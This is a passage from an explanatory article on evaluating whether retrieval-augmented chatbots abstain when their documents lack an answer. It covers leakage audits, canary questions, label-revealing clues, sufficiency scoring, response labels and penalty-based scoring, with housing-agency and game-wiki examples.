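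However, the accuracy figures for attempted questions appear to count premise denials as attempts, since Llama 3.3 abstained on 17.7% of the questions and its attempt rate is the remaining 82.3%. This lowers the accuracy of families that often deny that an item exists, such as Qwen3.5. If more than 55% of Qwen3.5's attempts were denials, its accuracy on the rest would exceed GPT-5's 26.7%. But denials are also evidence against exposure, because a model that had trained on the page about copper horse armour would be unlikely to claim that there is no such item.

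The audit could still miss partial exposure. Suppose a model would guess 9% of the answers correctly and has also learned a share k of them in training. Its score is

k + (1 − k) × 0.09

This stays below 19.8% until k reaches about 0.12, so the model could know about 35 of the 300 answers from training without the result looking unusual.

Comparing the same model's scores on answerable and unanswerable questions is more sensitive. Without retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.1% on the answerable questions, which concern older parts of the game, and only 10.6% on the unanswerable ones. One would expect such a drop if the model's training data included a lot about the game up to its cut-off in January 2025. The size of the drop isn't conclusive, since GPT-OSS 120B's score fell only from 31.4% to 19.8%. For a model with an unknown cut-off, a tester could also sort the unanswerable questions by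 the date of their source pages. Exposure during training should raise accuracy on questions from earlier pages but not on questions from pages created after the model's release.

### Using private or invented material

Unpublished facts, whether from internal procedures or from invented documents like RECTIFY's, are out of reach of both the model's memory and web search.

Outsiders can't check or repeat a test that uses private documents. A tester can publish invented documents, but later models may then train on them. Invented documents also tend to be tidier than real ones, with less repetition and fewer outdated pages. Models can also guess conventional details, such as an office opening at nine, so a closed-book run is still worthwhile.

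Invented subjects also make it harder to score replies that deny a question's premise. If a tester makes up a grant and the chatbot replies that no such grant exists, the reply is false within the fiction but true of the real world.

A tester can instead alter real material. In a test copy of the handbook, the agency could change the insulation grant from £2,000 to £2,350 and then remove every passage that gives the amount. It must also change any text that implies the old amount. If the chatbot then replies "£2,000", the figure probably comes from the model's memory, and if it replies "£2,350", the removal missed a passage. This test identifies the source of an answer more directly than a closed-book run.

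### Dropping questions the model can answer alone

With older public documents, the tester can do a closed-book run and drop every question that the model answers correctly. This is easy and works with any set of questions, but it changes the mix, because questions about well-known facts are the most likely to be dropped. For the housing agency, the run might remove questions about national tenancy rules and leave those about local office hours. If tenants mostly ask about the national rules, the remaining test represents their questions poorly.

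It also removes the questions that are probably hardest for a system to decline. A chatbot that has to keep to its handbook is most likely to break that rule when the model has a confident answer in memory. Removing such questions can make a system look much better, as the Gemini system's rise from 48% to 79% shows.

Comparing models is harder still. If the tester filters the questions separately for each model, every model takes a different test, and the model that can answer the most from memory gets the most obscure questions. Dropping every question that any model answers keeps the test the same for all of them, but the test shrinks with each model added. If ten models each answered 5% of the questions, and no two answered the same question, half of the questions would be dropped.

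It seems better to keep the questions and label them by whether the model answered them closed-book. The two groups test different abilities, so the tester can then report a separate abstention rate for each.

### Counting every answer as a violation

Under the strictest remedy, the tester records a violation whenever the system gives an answer that the knowledge base lacks, even if the answer is true. The tester doesn't need to know where the answer came from, so the test requires no cut-off dates or closed-book run.

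Do Rosario and colleagues took this approach with 18 questions, which they call canaries, whose answers they found missing while collecting web pages for a set of 1,000 questions. In August 2026 they ran the full set three times on commercial retrieval-augmented systems from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which gave 54 canary trials per system. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so they have an interest in the result. To limit its effect, they hid the systems' names from the judges and published the prompts, responses and votes.

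| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underlying model** | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| **Violations in 54 trials** | 12 (22.2%) | 53 (98.1%) | 9 (16.7%) |
| **Share of violations that were factually correct** | 6 of 12 (50%) | 33 of 53 (62%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| **Factually wrong answers in 54 trials** | 6 (11%) | 20 (37%) | 3 (6%) |
| **Tester's prompt included an instruction to decline** | Yes | Yes | No |

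Across the three systems, 45 of the 74 violations (61%) were factually correct, so an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as successes. The Gemini system had the highest accuracy over the whole test, at 96.8%, and abstained on only 0.2% of responses. Counting only the wrong answers to canaries would narrow the gap between Gemini and the others but would not change the order.

The systems didn't all receive the same prompt. OpenAI's and Google's got a message telling them to use only the knowledge base and explaining how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, so it never received the instruction to decline, which the team discovered in the logs afterwards. They argue that this worked against their own product, which had the fewest violations even without the instruction. That is a fair point, but a commercial platform may add its own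 instructions, so the underlying model may still have been told to decline.

Retrieval may explain part of the difference too. In 89% of the cases where CustomGPT.ai's system declined an ordinary question, its retrieval had returned no citations. Gemini's retriever attached passages to almost every request. Abstaining is much easier when the search returns nothing than when it returns five related passages that lack the answer.

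Do Rosario and colleagues attribute the correct violations to memory, but they don't rule out that the system found the answers in passages they missed. They conclude that the collection of 1,000 pages lacked each canary's answer because the page collected for that canary lacked it. Another page could still contain the answer, although this is unlikely if the pages concern unrelated questions. A closed-book baseline using GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of all the questions correctly, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy on the 18 canaries. The system using Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in 33 of its 54 canary trials. Gemini 3 Flash may simply know more than GPT-5.4, and a closed-book run with Gemini 3 Flash could test this.

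### Eighteen questions or 54 trials

The study gives a 95% interval for each violation rate. For OpenAI's 12 violations in 54 trials, the interval runs from 13% to 35%. This calculation treats the trials as independent, but they consist of 18 questions asked three times each. If a system always responds to a question in the same way, the second and third runs add no information about how it would handle other gaps. With a correlation of ρ between repeats of the same question, the effective number of trials is

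54 / (1 + 2ρ)

This equals 54 if the repeats are unrelated and 18 if they always agree. At the question level, the paper counts 4 violations out of 18 for OpenAI and 3 out of 18 for CustomGPT.ai. Three times those counts gives exactly 12 and 9, so the systems seem to have answered the same few canaries in every run. The intervals should therefore be based on 18 questions:

| System | 95% interval, 54 independent trials | 95% interval, 18 questions |
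|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13–35% | 9–45% |
| Gemini | 90–100% | 82–100% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9–29% | 6–39% |

(Gemini's 53 violations mean that it answered every canary in at least two of the three runs, so its row uses 18 out of 18.)

Gemini's interval is still well above the other two, so the difference is convincing for this set of questions. The data can't show whether CustomGPT.ai or OpenAI does better, as Do Rosario and colleagues acknowledge. To estimate a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, a tester would need about 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 different questions. Repeating the same 18 questions more often would mainly show how consistent the systems are.

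### Is a correct answer from memory an error?

Do Rosario and colleagues think it is. They argue that organisations buy these systems on the understanding that they answer from the documents or say that they can't. A correct answer to a canary shows that the system answers even when its documents don't support the answer. The model's memory is often right about public facts, but it wouldn't contain the correct answers about private contracts or medical records, so the same behaviour would produce made-up answers. They present this last claim as a hypothesis because they didn't test private documents.

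Their data do show that answers without support are more likely to be wrong. Of the 74 answers to canaries, 29 (39%) were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% of the answers the systems gave over the whole test. A user who sees only the answer may be unable to tell whether it has support.

Requiring the chatbot to answer from the documents also gives the agency more control over its answers. If the agency raises the damp-repair grant from £1,200 to £1,500, it can update the handbook the same day. A chatbot that answers from memory would still give the old figure, and staff couldn't correct it by editing the handbook.

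Thakur and colleagues argue for letting models use both the supplied text and their memory. They tested a restrictive prompt from an earlier test, which limits models to the supplied text, on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions. Each question came with only its top-ranked chunk. Nine configurations of six models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the team's own prompt, which permits answers from memory, the models declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

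This experiment probably overstates how often a document-only rule makes a model refuse answerable questions. The model received only one chunk per question, and for 54% of the answerable questions that chunk wasn't the one the question came from, so a model that followed the rule had to decline many of them. The main experiment provided five chunks, which included the right one 91% of the time, so the same rule should cause far fewer unnecessary refusals there.

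Thakur and colleagues also argue that restricting a model to the supplied text tests only whether it can detect if the answer is there. They want to test whether it can also detect when its own memory lacks the answer, so they count an abstention as correct only when neither the documents nor the model's memory can supply the answer.

The rule also determines how much the tester needs to know about the model's memory. If the model may answer only from the documents, a question keeps its out-of-database label whatever the model remembers. If it may also answer from memory, a remembered fact makes the question answerable for that model. To show that the model should abstain, the tester then needs facts that postdate its training, private material, or test runs without the documents.

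The document-only rule seems better for a benefits chatbot, because a wrong amount could cost a tenant money, but a game assistant's guesses may be useful enough to justify occasional mistakes. A system could also distinguish what the documents say from what the model remembers: "The handbook doesn't mention this grant. I recall a figure of £1,200, but please confirm it with the office."

The system's instructions should clearly state whichever rule the tester chooses. DECLINECRAFT's prompt tells models to refuse if the "provided context or your own knowledge does not contain the answer". This could reasonably mean refusing whenever either source lacks the answer, but the team intended models to refuse only when both do.

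## Removing clues that mark a question as unanswerable

A question can be correctly labelled unanswerable and still be too easy to decline. Suppose the tester writes "How much does the new damp-repair grant, announced in June, pay?" The handbook dates from March, so the chatbot could decline because of the word "June" without judging any of the passages. A tenant would more likely ask about "the damp-repair grant", and the chatbot might then quote the £2,000 insulation figure. The clue therefore raises the test score without making the chatbot any better at handling tenants' questions.

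### Clues in the wording

Questions written from announcements tend to copy the announcements' wording. Thakur and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate for DECLINECRAFT that contained a word from a list of novelty cues, including "new", "recently", "latest", "added", "announced" and "no longer", as well as any month or year from 2000 on. They kept the list out of the question writer's prompt because, in a pilot, including the banned words made the phrasing stiffer and made answerable and unanswerable questions easier to tell apart.

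A word list catches only the clues the tester thought of. The unanswerable questions may also differ from the controls in length, formality or sentence pattern, especially if they come from different places. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines SelfAware, a public question set whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. A simple classifier given only the words of each question separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A system could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognising a type of question, without determining whether it can answer them.

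Thakur and colleagues ran a similar check. Unanswerable questions have to name new items such as copper horse armour, so they first deleted every word that appears in the title of a wiki page, which left mostly phrasing. On the finished test the classifier's AUC was 0.57. A useless classifier also strays from 0.5 by chance, with a standard error of

√((a + b + 1) / (12ab))

for a questions of one kind and b of the other. With 700 and 300 questions this is 0.02, so the two kinds probably do differ in phrasing, but only slightly.

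The team also used this check to choose the model that writes the questions. They picked Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, whose questions had an AUC of 0.52, over Gemma 4 31B (0.57) and Qwen3 235B-A22B (0.65). Each trial had fewer than 190 questions and a standard error of about 0.04, so the results cast doubt on Qwen3 235B-A22B but don't separate the other two.

With the item names left in, the AUC on the finished test rises to 0.80. The classifier learned from the labels that words for new items go with unanswerable questions. A tested model doesn't have the labels, so the higher AUC matters less. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much this kind of training raises scores on tests about images and video. On VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, a model without the video scored 24.7 before training on the text and answers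 of the other questions in the test, and 42.7 after. A developer who tunes a chatbot on half of an out-of-database test could teach it similar clues, so questions from one source page should all go in the same half.

### Clues in the retrieved text

A system can refuse a question simply because the retrieved text is on a different topic, as with the football question put to the housing chatbot. Word overlap is a subtler version of this clue. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tests it on SQuAD 2.0 by counting how many of a question's words appear in its passage. The paper reports pairwise accuracy, the share of answerable-unanswerable pairs in which the answerable question has the higher overlap, with ties counting half. Word overlap scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when annotators had written them about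 the same passage.

DECLINECRAFT's scenarios reduce such clues by bringing related chunks into the search results, which happened for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. Removing the scenarios made all 10 models tested abstain more often. The average rate of correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, while the models attempted the answerable questions about as often as before. This comparison left the scenario out of both the search query and the model's prompt, so it can't show whether the related chunks or the longer prompts made abstention harder.

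Even then, a new name is still a clue. The words "damp-repair grant" appear nowhere in the March handbook, and a chatbot could learn to decline whenever a name in the question is missing from the retrieved text. That would often be sensible, but it wouldn't help when the handbook names the insulation grant without saying how long an application takes. A test should include some questions about missing details like this. It should also include answerable control questions in the tenant's own words, such as "money for lagging the loft", so that an unfamiliar phrase doesn't always mean a missing answer.

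### Substitution, deletion and question swap

Chen and colleagues studied whether a system can judge if its passages are sufficient before a model writes an answer. Models judge this badly on their own. The team gave 600 questions, half with sufficient passages and half with insufficient ones, to 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. The models also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages. Larger commercial models may do better, since none of the 12 was near the frontier.

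To measure the judgement fairly, the team needed insufficient passages whose label couldn't be guessed from other clues. They used three kinds of pair, illustrated with the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and another says that he was born in 1969, so together they are sufficient.

- **Substitution** replaces a necessary passage with a related one. The passage with the birth year gives way to one about an award that the film won in 2019. The number of passages stays the same, but the replacement may share fewer words with the question.
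- **Deletion** removes the passage with the birth year and leaves only the one about who directed the film. The smaller number of passages can reveal the label.
- **Question swap** keeps both passages and asks where the director was born. The passages don't say, but the wording of the new question can be a clue.

The position of a passage can also be a clue, for example if the replacement always comes last. The team therefore shuffled the passages in the pairs they built from HotpotQA. For deletion, they used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, because its questions come with between one and 120 passages. The number of passages therefore reveals little about whether a question can be answered, and predictions based on that number alone score 0.563.

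### The three signals in RINSE

The team's scorer, RINSE, combines three signals, each aimed at a different way for passages to fall short.

1. **Content coverage** checks whether the passages deal with every part of the question. The program cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each piece in any one source. If the passages cover damp and grants in general but not a damp-repair grant, some pieces match poorly.
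2. **Answer span** checks whether any passage offers an answer. A small model trained to pick answers out of text compares its best candidate phrase with the option "no answer", and the program keeps the largest margin over all the passages.
3. **Cross-passage evidence** is for facts spread over several passages. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model processes the question with the five best-matching passages. The program takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and measures how closely it resembles the states that sufficient passages produced in training.

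All three signals tend to change with the number of passages, so the program corrects for this before adding them. For a question q and a set E of |E| passages, the score is

s(q, E) = Σ (hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

where hᵣ is the raw value of signal r, cᵣ is its usual value for a set of that size, and μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected values in training. Each signal has equal weight. A higher score means that the passages are more likely to be sufficient, and the person running the system chooses the cut-off.

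### Results, and how far simple clues explain them

Chen and colleagues compared RINSE with 10 earlier methods on six datasets. For each test, they fitted RINSE without data from that dataset's family. RINSE averaged 0.837 in pairwise accuracy. The best earlier method, Self-RAG, averaged 0.746, and a frontier model, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 0.784 when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient. RINSE took about 37 milliseconds per question on one GPU.

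The team also published scores for methods that don't check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. These methods use the number of passages, the lowest share of the question's important words found in any passage, or a classifier that receives only the question or only the passages. The second column below gives the best of these scores for each dataset.

| Dataset and kind of pair | Best simple clue | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
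|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, question swap | 0.607 (question only) | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| Fresh Wikipedia, question swap | 0.939 (word coverage) | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| HotpotQA, substitution | 0.941 (word coverage) | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue, substitution | 0.759 (passages only) | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| NeoQA, deletion | 0.568 (passages only) | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| IIRC, original labels | 0.891 (number of passages) | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
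| **Average** | **0.784** | **0.837** | **0.746** | **0.784** |

Someone who knew which clue to use for each dataset would match the frontier model's average without judging any evidence. The comparison is unfair because the column shows the best clue for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, and some of the classifiers trained on labels from the same dataset. Still, it shows how easily the way a test was built can produce a good score. On HotpotQA, the replacement passages typically covered 4.6% of the question's important words, compared with 44.8% for the passages they replaced, and this clue alone scored higher than RINSE.

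A better comparison uses only pairs that match on the clue. On HotpotQA pairs with equal word coverage, RINSE scored 0.776 and the frontier model 0.709. On IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, they scored about the same, 0.773 and 0.774. RINSE kept a lead of 0.077 on matched NeoQA pairs and 0.105 on matched MuSiQue pairs, so clues don't account for all of its advantage, though each check controlled for only one clue. For example, the sufficient side still had fewer passages in all but one of the 832 matched NeoQA pairs.

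Adding the same passages to both sides of a pair also hides some clues. With 20 added passages, the word-coverage score on HotpotQA fell from 0.941 to 0.510, because one of the added passages usually had the lowest coverage on both sides. The classifier that received only the passages still scored 0.743, so other differences between the two sides remained.

The scoring also puts the frontier model at a disadvantage. The model gave yes-or-no labels, so it tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie earned half a point. If 40% of pairs were ties, an average of 0.784 would mean that it ranked 58.4% of pairs correctly and only 1.6% wrongly. The same model might well score higher than RINSE if it gave graded ratings. It already leads on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. Those questions are the most like a tenant's question about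 something the handbook doesn't cover.

RINSE still worked on passages from real retrievers. The team compared the top five passages from a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever, and kept 3,149 pairs in which only one set contained all the necessary passages. RINSE averaged 0.813 and the frontier model 0.800. As a filter in front of the 12 generators, RINSE reduced the share of questions they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

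### A procedure for finding clues

A tester can apply the same kind of audit to an out-of-database test before running any chatbot on it.

1. **Build matched controls.** Use the same writer, prompt and question form for both kinds, and match their subjects, lengths and types of answer. "How much does the insulation grant pay?" is a good control for the damp-repair question.
2. **Predict the label from the question alone.** Train a simple text classifier on most of the questions and score it on the rest, rotating until every question has had a turn. Keep matched pairs and questions from one page together, so that the classifier can't profit from having trained on a close relative.
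3. **Predict the label from retrieval scores alone.** Give a second classifier the top score, the gap between the first and fifth scores, and the share of the question's words that appear in the chunks.
4. **Revise the questions if either classifier succeeds, and repeat.** The classifier's most heavily weighted words or scores indicate what to change.

Two existing tests show how to match unanswerable questions with answerable ones. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) takes 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same paragraph, and allows at most three pairs per Wikipedia article. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation, matches 100 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones on topic, local cues and response format. Its annotators also recorded whether someone could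 guess each answer from a filename, a template or general knowledge.

Small tests make the second step unreliable. With 100 questions of each kind, a classifier that guesses at random will often score anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. With 300 of each, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55. A score inside the range doesn't prove that the questions contain no clues. Brown and colleagues call their own measure a lower bound because a stronger classifier might find more.

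Deleting the most predictable questions is the quickest revision, but rewriting them is usually better. For the fresh Wikipedia set, Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of filtering on question text, each removing the most predictable 8% of question groups. A classifier given only the questions still scored 0.656 afterwards. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters, which lowered a fine-tuned model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues compare every method with random removal of the same number of questions, a useful check on whether the choice of questions made the difference.

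### When a retrieval score is a fair signal

Wording that gives away the label is always a flaw, but a retrieval score that predicts the label may be a good reason for a working system to abstain. A low score is evidence that the knowledge base has nothing on the subject, and checking it takes very little computation. Thakur and colleagues mention Almanac, a medical system that abstains when its retrieval score falls below a threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a filter that uses only embeddings to reject questions from outside the knowledge base's domain, and found it faster and cheaper than asking a language model. *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024) uses statistical tests for the same purpose.

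The top retrieval score is a weaker signal when a question needs reasoning as well as a match of meaning. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well this score predicts whether a retriever has found at least one relevant document. The best retriever reached an AUC of 0.754 on ordinary search tasks, but on questions that need logical reasoning the AUC was between 0.520 and 0.611. The gap between the first score and a later one worked better. A system that answered only the 10% of reasoning questions with the largest gaps got 74.1% right, compared with 65.8% when it answered the 10% with the highest top scores and 63.5% when it answered all of them.

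A test in which retrieval scores separate the two kinds of question may therefore measure only the easier task of rejecting questions that don't resemble anything in the knowledge base. Suppose a score threshold rejects 85% of the unanswerable questions in the housing agency's test and 10% of the controls. A chatbot that combines this threshold with a model that never abstains would have an abstention rate of 85%. If tenants ask mostly about grants that resemble those in the handbook, the scores will be high, the threshold might reject only 20% of the questions, and the model will make up answers to the rest. The threshold is worth keeping, but the test hasn't measured whether the model itself can abstain.

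The tester shouldn't try to make retrieval scores useless, though. A chunk that contains the answer will usually match the question better than its neighbours do, so some difference in scores is natural. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly removes this difference by pairing each table that answers a question with near-copies that don't. The best embedding retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%, roughly what a random pick within the group would achieve. Answer F1 fell from 0.755 when the model received the right table to at most 0.330 when it received five retrieved ones, so controls that hard would mostly measure the retriever.

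A reasonable compromise is to include many unanswerable questions whose retrieval scores fall in the same range as the controls', and to report results separately for low, middle and high scores. The tester should also report how well the score threshold performs alone. If the threshold refuses 60% of the unanswerable questions and the full chatbot refuses 85%, while both refuse the same share of controls, the chatbot is using information beyond the scores. Where the scores overlap, the threshold can barely separate the two groups, so the chatbot has to judge the passages.

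## Scoring the responses

After the system has responded to every question, testers assign each response one of a few labels, usually with a language model as judge, and calculate rates from the labels. Matching against a fixed phrase won't work, because a model can decline in many different wordings and can both decline and answer in the same response. The choice of labels can change which system scores best.

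### Three responses to one question

Thakur and colleagues print three real responses to their question about copper horse armour, which gives 4 armour points.

- **Abstention.** Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. It added that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists, since the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.
- **Premise denial.** Qwen3 32B, which wrote out its reasoning first, replied that copper horse armour is "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. It then offered the 7 points of golden horse armour, in case the player had meant that.
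- **Unsupported answer.** Llama 3.3 70B replied that the armour gives 8 points.

(These aren't a fair comparison of the three models. Llama answered without retrieval, and it abstained when it received the wiki pages.)

A response is an abstention if it acknowledges that the information is missing and does not deny that the thing asked about exists or answer anyway. It is a premise denial if it asserts, without support, that the thing doesn't exist, regardless of what follows. Qwen's response is therefore a premise denial, even though it contains two numbers. Any other response is an attempted answer. An attempted answer to an out-of-database question is unsupported even when it is right, so a model that correctly guessed 4 points would get the same label as Llama.

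### Why a premise denial isn't an abstention

DECLINECRAFT's knowledge base dates from 31 March 2025, when the wiki had no page on copper horse armour. A player asking in September 2026 is asking about a later version of the game, and the old pages don't show whether that version includes the item. A model that relies on them can at most say that the item doesn't appear there. Thakur and colleagues count a denial as a failure even if it was true on the date of the knowledge base, because the model had no grounds for assuming it was still true.

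The two responses also have different consequences. A tenant who hears that the handbook doesn't mention a damp-repair grant may ring the grants office, while one who hears that there is no such grant probably won't apply.

One reasonable objection is that DECLINECRAFT's prompt doesn't tell models that the game may contain items newer than their knowledge, so a model might assume that the question concerns the version it knows. Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether a warning would reduce denials. A tester can address this by putting the date of the knowledge base in the system's instructions, which any deployed chatbot should probably have anyway.

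Some researchers would still count a denial as a success because the model avoided inventing a number. When models received five wiki chunks, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. Counting denials as well raises these rates to 72.0% and 73.9%, which eliminates the gap of almost 35 points. Averaged over all 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rate rises from 56.4% to 70.2%. The study's findings about retrieval hold under either scoring method, but its findings about reasoning and release date hold only if denials don't count.

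### Refusals with something attached

Many responses don't fit neatly under one label. Thakur and colleagues give their judge detailed rules and 15 worked examples for these cases, while Peng and colleagues ask their judge to decide separately whether the response answered the question and whether it was acceptable. The table applies both sets of rules to invented replies to the question "How much does the damp-repair grant pay?" Some entries are judgement calls, since neither set of rules covers every case.

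| Reply | DECLINECRAFT label | UAEval4RAG: answered? | UAEval4RAG: acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The handbook doesn't give the amount." | Abstention | No | Yes |
| "The handbook doesn't give the amount. The insulation grant pays up to £2,000." | Abstention | No | Yes |
| "The handbook doesn't mention it, so there is no such grant." | Premise denial | No | Unclear |
| "The handbook doesn't mention it, but it probably pays £2,000, like the insulation grant." | Attempted answer | Yes | Probably |
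| "It may pay around £2,000." | Attempted answer | Yes | No |
| "Which grant do you mean?" | Unclear | Asks for clarification | Unclear |

The scoring rules disagree most on the fourth reply. Thakur and colleagues count a refusal followed by a guess as an answer, even when the guess is based on a similar item. For out-of-database requests, Peng and colleagues accept any response that points out that the data is insufficient, as this one does. The stricter rule seems better for a benefits chatbot, because a tenant who reads "£2,000" may well plan around it. The second reply is different because it gives the £2,000 as a fact about another grant, not as the answer.

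Asking for clarification is a good response to a vague question, but nothing the tenant adds can supply an amount that is missing from the handbook. At best the request delays the abstention, and a one-turn test can't show what the chatbot would do next. DECLINECRAFT's prompt makes abstentions harder to tell apart from clarification requests, because it asks models to decline with a sentence that ends in what they "would need to know". Its judge therefore counts a response that doubts whether an item exists as abstention, but one that says the item doesn't exist, such as "I would need to know what you mean, as that block does not exist", as denial.

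A tester doesn't have to settle these scoring rules in advance if they label clarifications separately and mark every guess that follows an admission of missing data. Anyone who prefers another rule can then recalculate the rates without judging the responses again.

### Measures for both kinds of question

Peng and colleagues calculate four rates on the unanswerable requests. Three of them add up to 100%: the share of responses that answer (the answered ratio), the share that decline (the unanswered ratio) and the share that ask for more detail (the clarification ratio). The fourth, the acceptable ratio, is the share that meet a standard for that kind of request. For an out-of-database request, the model must refuse explicitly or point out that the knowledge base lacks the data.

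A response can decline a request and still be unacceptable. When a user asks a text-only system to play a recording of the storming of the Bastille, "I couldn't find one" counts as unanswered but unacceptable, since the system should explain that it can't play audio. The standards differ by kind of request, so an acceptable ratio averaged over all six kinds, as in most of the paper's results, isn't an abstention rate for out-of-database questions. A tester who cares about gaps in the knowledge base should calculate that rate separately.

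DECLINECRAFT has one main rate for each kind of question:

Correct Abstention Rate (CAR) = abstentions on unanswerable questions / unanswerable questions

Answerable Attempt Rate (AAR) = attempts at answerable questions / answerable questions

The second rate is necessary because a system can raise the first just by refusing more questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers trained to abstain when the documents lack an answer, has a CAR of 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempts only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The other models in the study correctly answered an average of 65.7% of the 395 answerable questions that it declined.

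An attempt can be wrong, so the controls also need an accuracy score. DECLINECRAFT's Answer Accuracy uses the same three judges and scale as its leakage audit, and abstentions again score 0. The accuracy score also catches false denials on the controls, which AAR counts as attempts.

Testers also need a rule for missing responses. Thakur and colleagues limited each response to 16,000 tokens, including any reasoning, and excluded from CAR and AAR the responses that hit the limit without a final answer. Only 1.9% of all responses were excluded this way, but they were concentrated in a few models. For Qwen3.5 35B-A3B with reasoning on, 138 of the 300 unanswerable questions are missing from the comparison with its other setting, apparently because of this limit. Its CAR of 38.9% is therefore based on the remaining 162 questions, and counting the missing responses as failures would lower it to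 21%. Testers should report the number of missing responses for each system as well as the overall number.

### Combining the rates into one score

Thakur and colleagues combine their two rates in a balanced F1 score, which treats the two kinds of question as equally common. With both rates as fractions, their formula simplifies to

Balanced F1 = 2 × AAR / (AAR + 2 − CAR)

Gemma 4 31B has an AAR of 0.957 and a CAR of 0.833, so it scores 1.914 / 2.124, or 90.1%. A system that always abstains scores 0. One that decides by coin toss whether to answer scores 50%, and one that answers everything scores 66.7%, although neither of these two can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A score of 70% may therefore look respectable even though the system almost never abstains.

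Peng and colleagues use a weighted average instead, which they call the joint score:

Joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

One of their systems answered 88.4% of the answerable questions correctly and had an acceptable ratio of 49.0%, so its joint score is 0.7 × 88.4 + 0.3 × 49.0 = 76.6%. With a stricter prompt, which told the model to use only the context and otherwise decline, the same system answered 74.8% of the answerable questions correctly and had an acceptable ratio of 82.3%, so the weights determine which prompt scores higher.

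| Weight on correctness | Default prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.7 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 76.3% |

The two prompts tie at a weight of 0.71, almost exactly the weight in the paper. Peng and colleagues stress that no weight suits every system and that users should choose their own. The share of real questions that the knowledge base can answer is a sensible starting point. If 90% of the tenants' questions in the housing agency's logs are answerable, a weight of 0.9 would favour the default prompt by a wide margin. But this weighting treats an invented grant amount as no worse than a needless refusal, which the agency might not accept. The tester should publish both components so that others can apply their own weights.

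### A penalty for wrong answers

Ordinary accuracy gives a point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. They imagine two otherwise similar models, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses when unsure. The guesser scores higher because some guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to bluff. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because adding a few tests for invented answers won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

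Do Rosario and colleagues apply this argument to retrieval-augmented systems. They give 1 point for a correct answer, subtract k points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. Suppose a system's answer has probability p of being correct. The expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p − k(1 − p) is greater than 0. Rearranging gives

p > k / (k + 1)

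If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero, then answering and abstaining are equally good at a confidence of k/(k + 1). With k set to 4, the value used by do Rosario and colleagues, a system should answer only if it is more than 80% confident. At 60% confidence, answering loses a point on average (0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1), and at 90% it gains half a point. Ordinary accuracy sets k to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile.

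The tester can derive k from staff time. If a correct answer saves the agency 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to put right, k is 4. This assumes that an abstention takes up no staff time, which isn't quite true if the tenant then phones the office.

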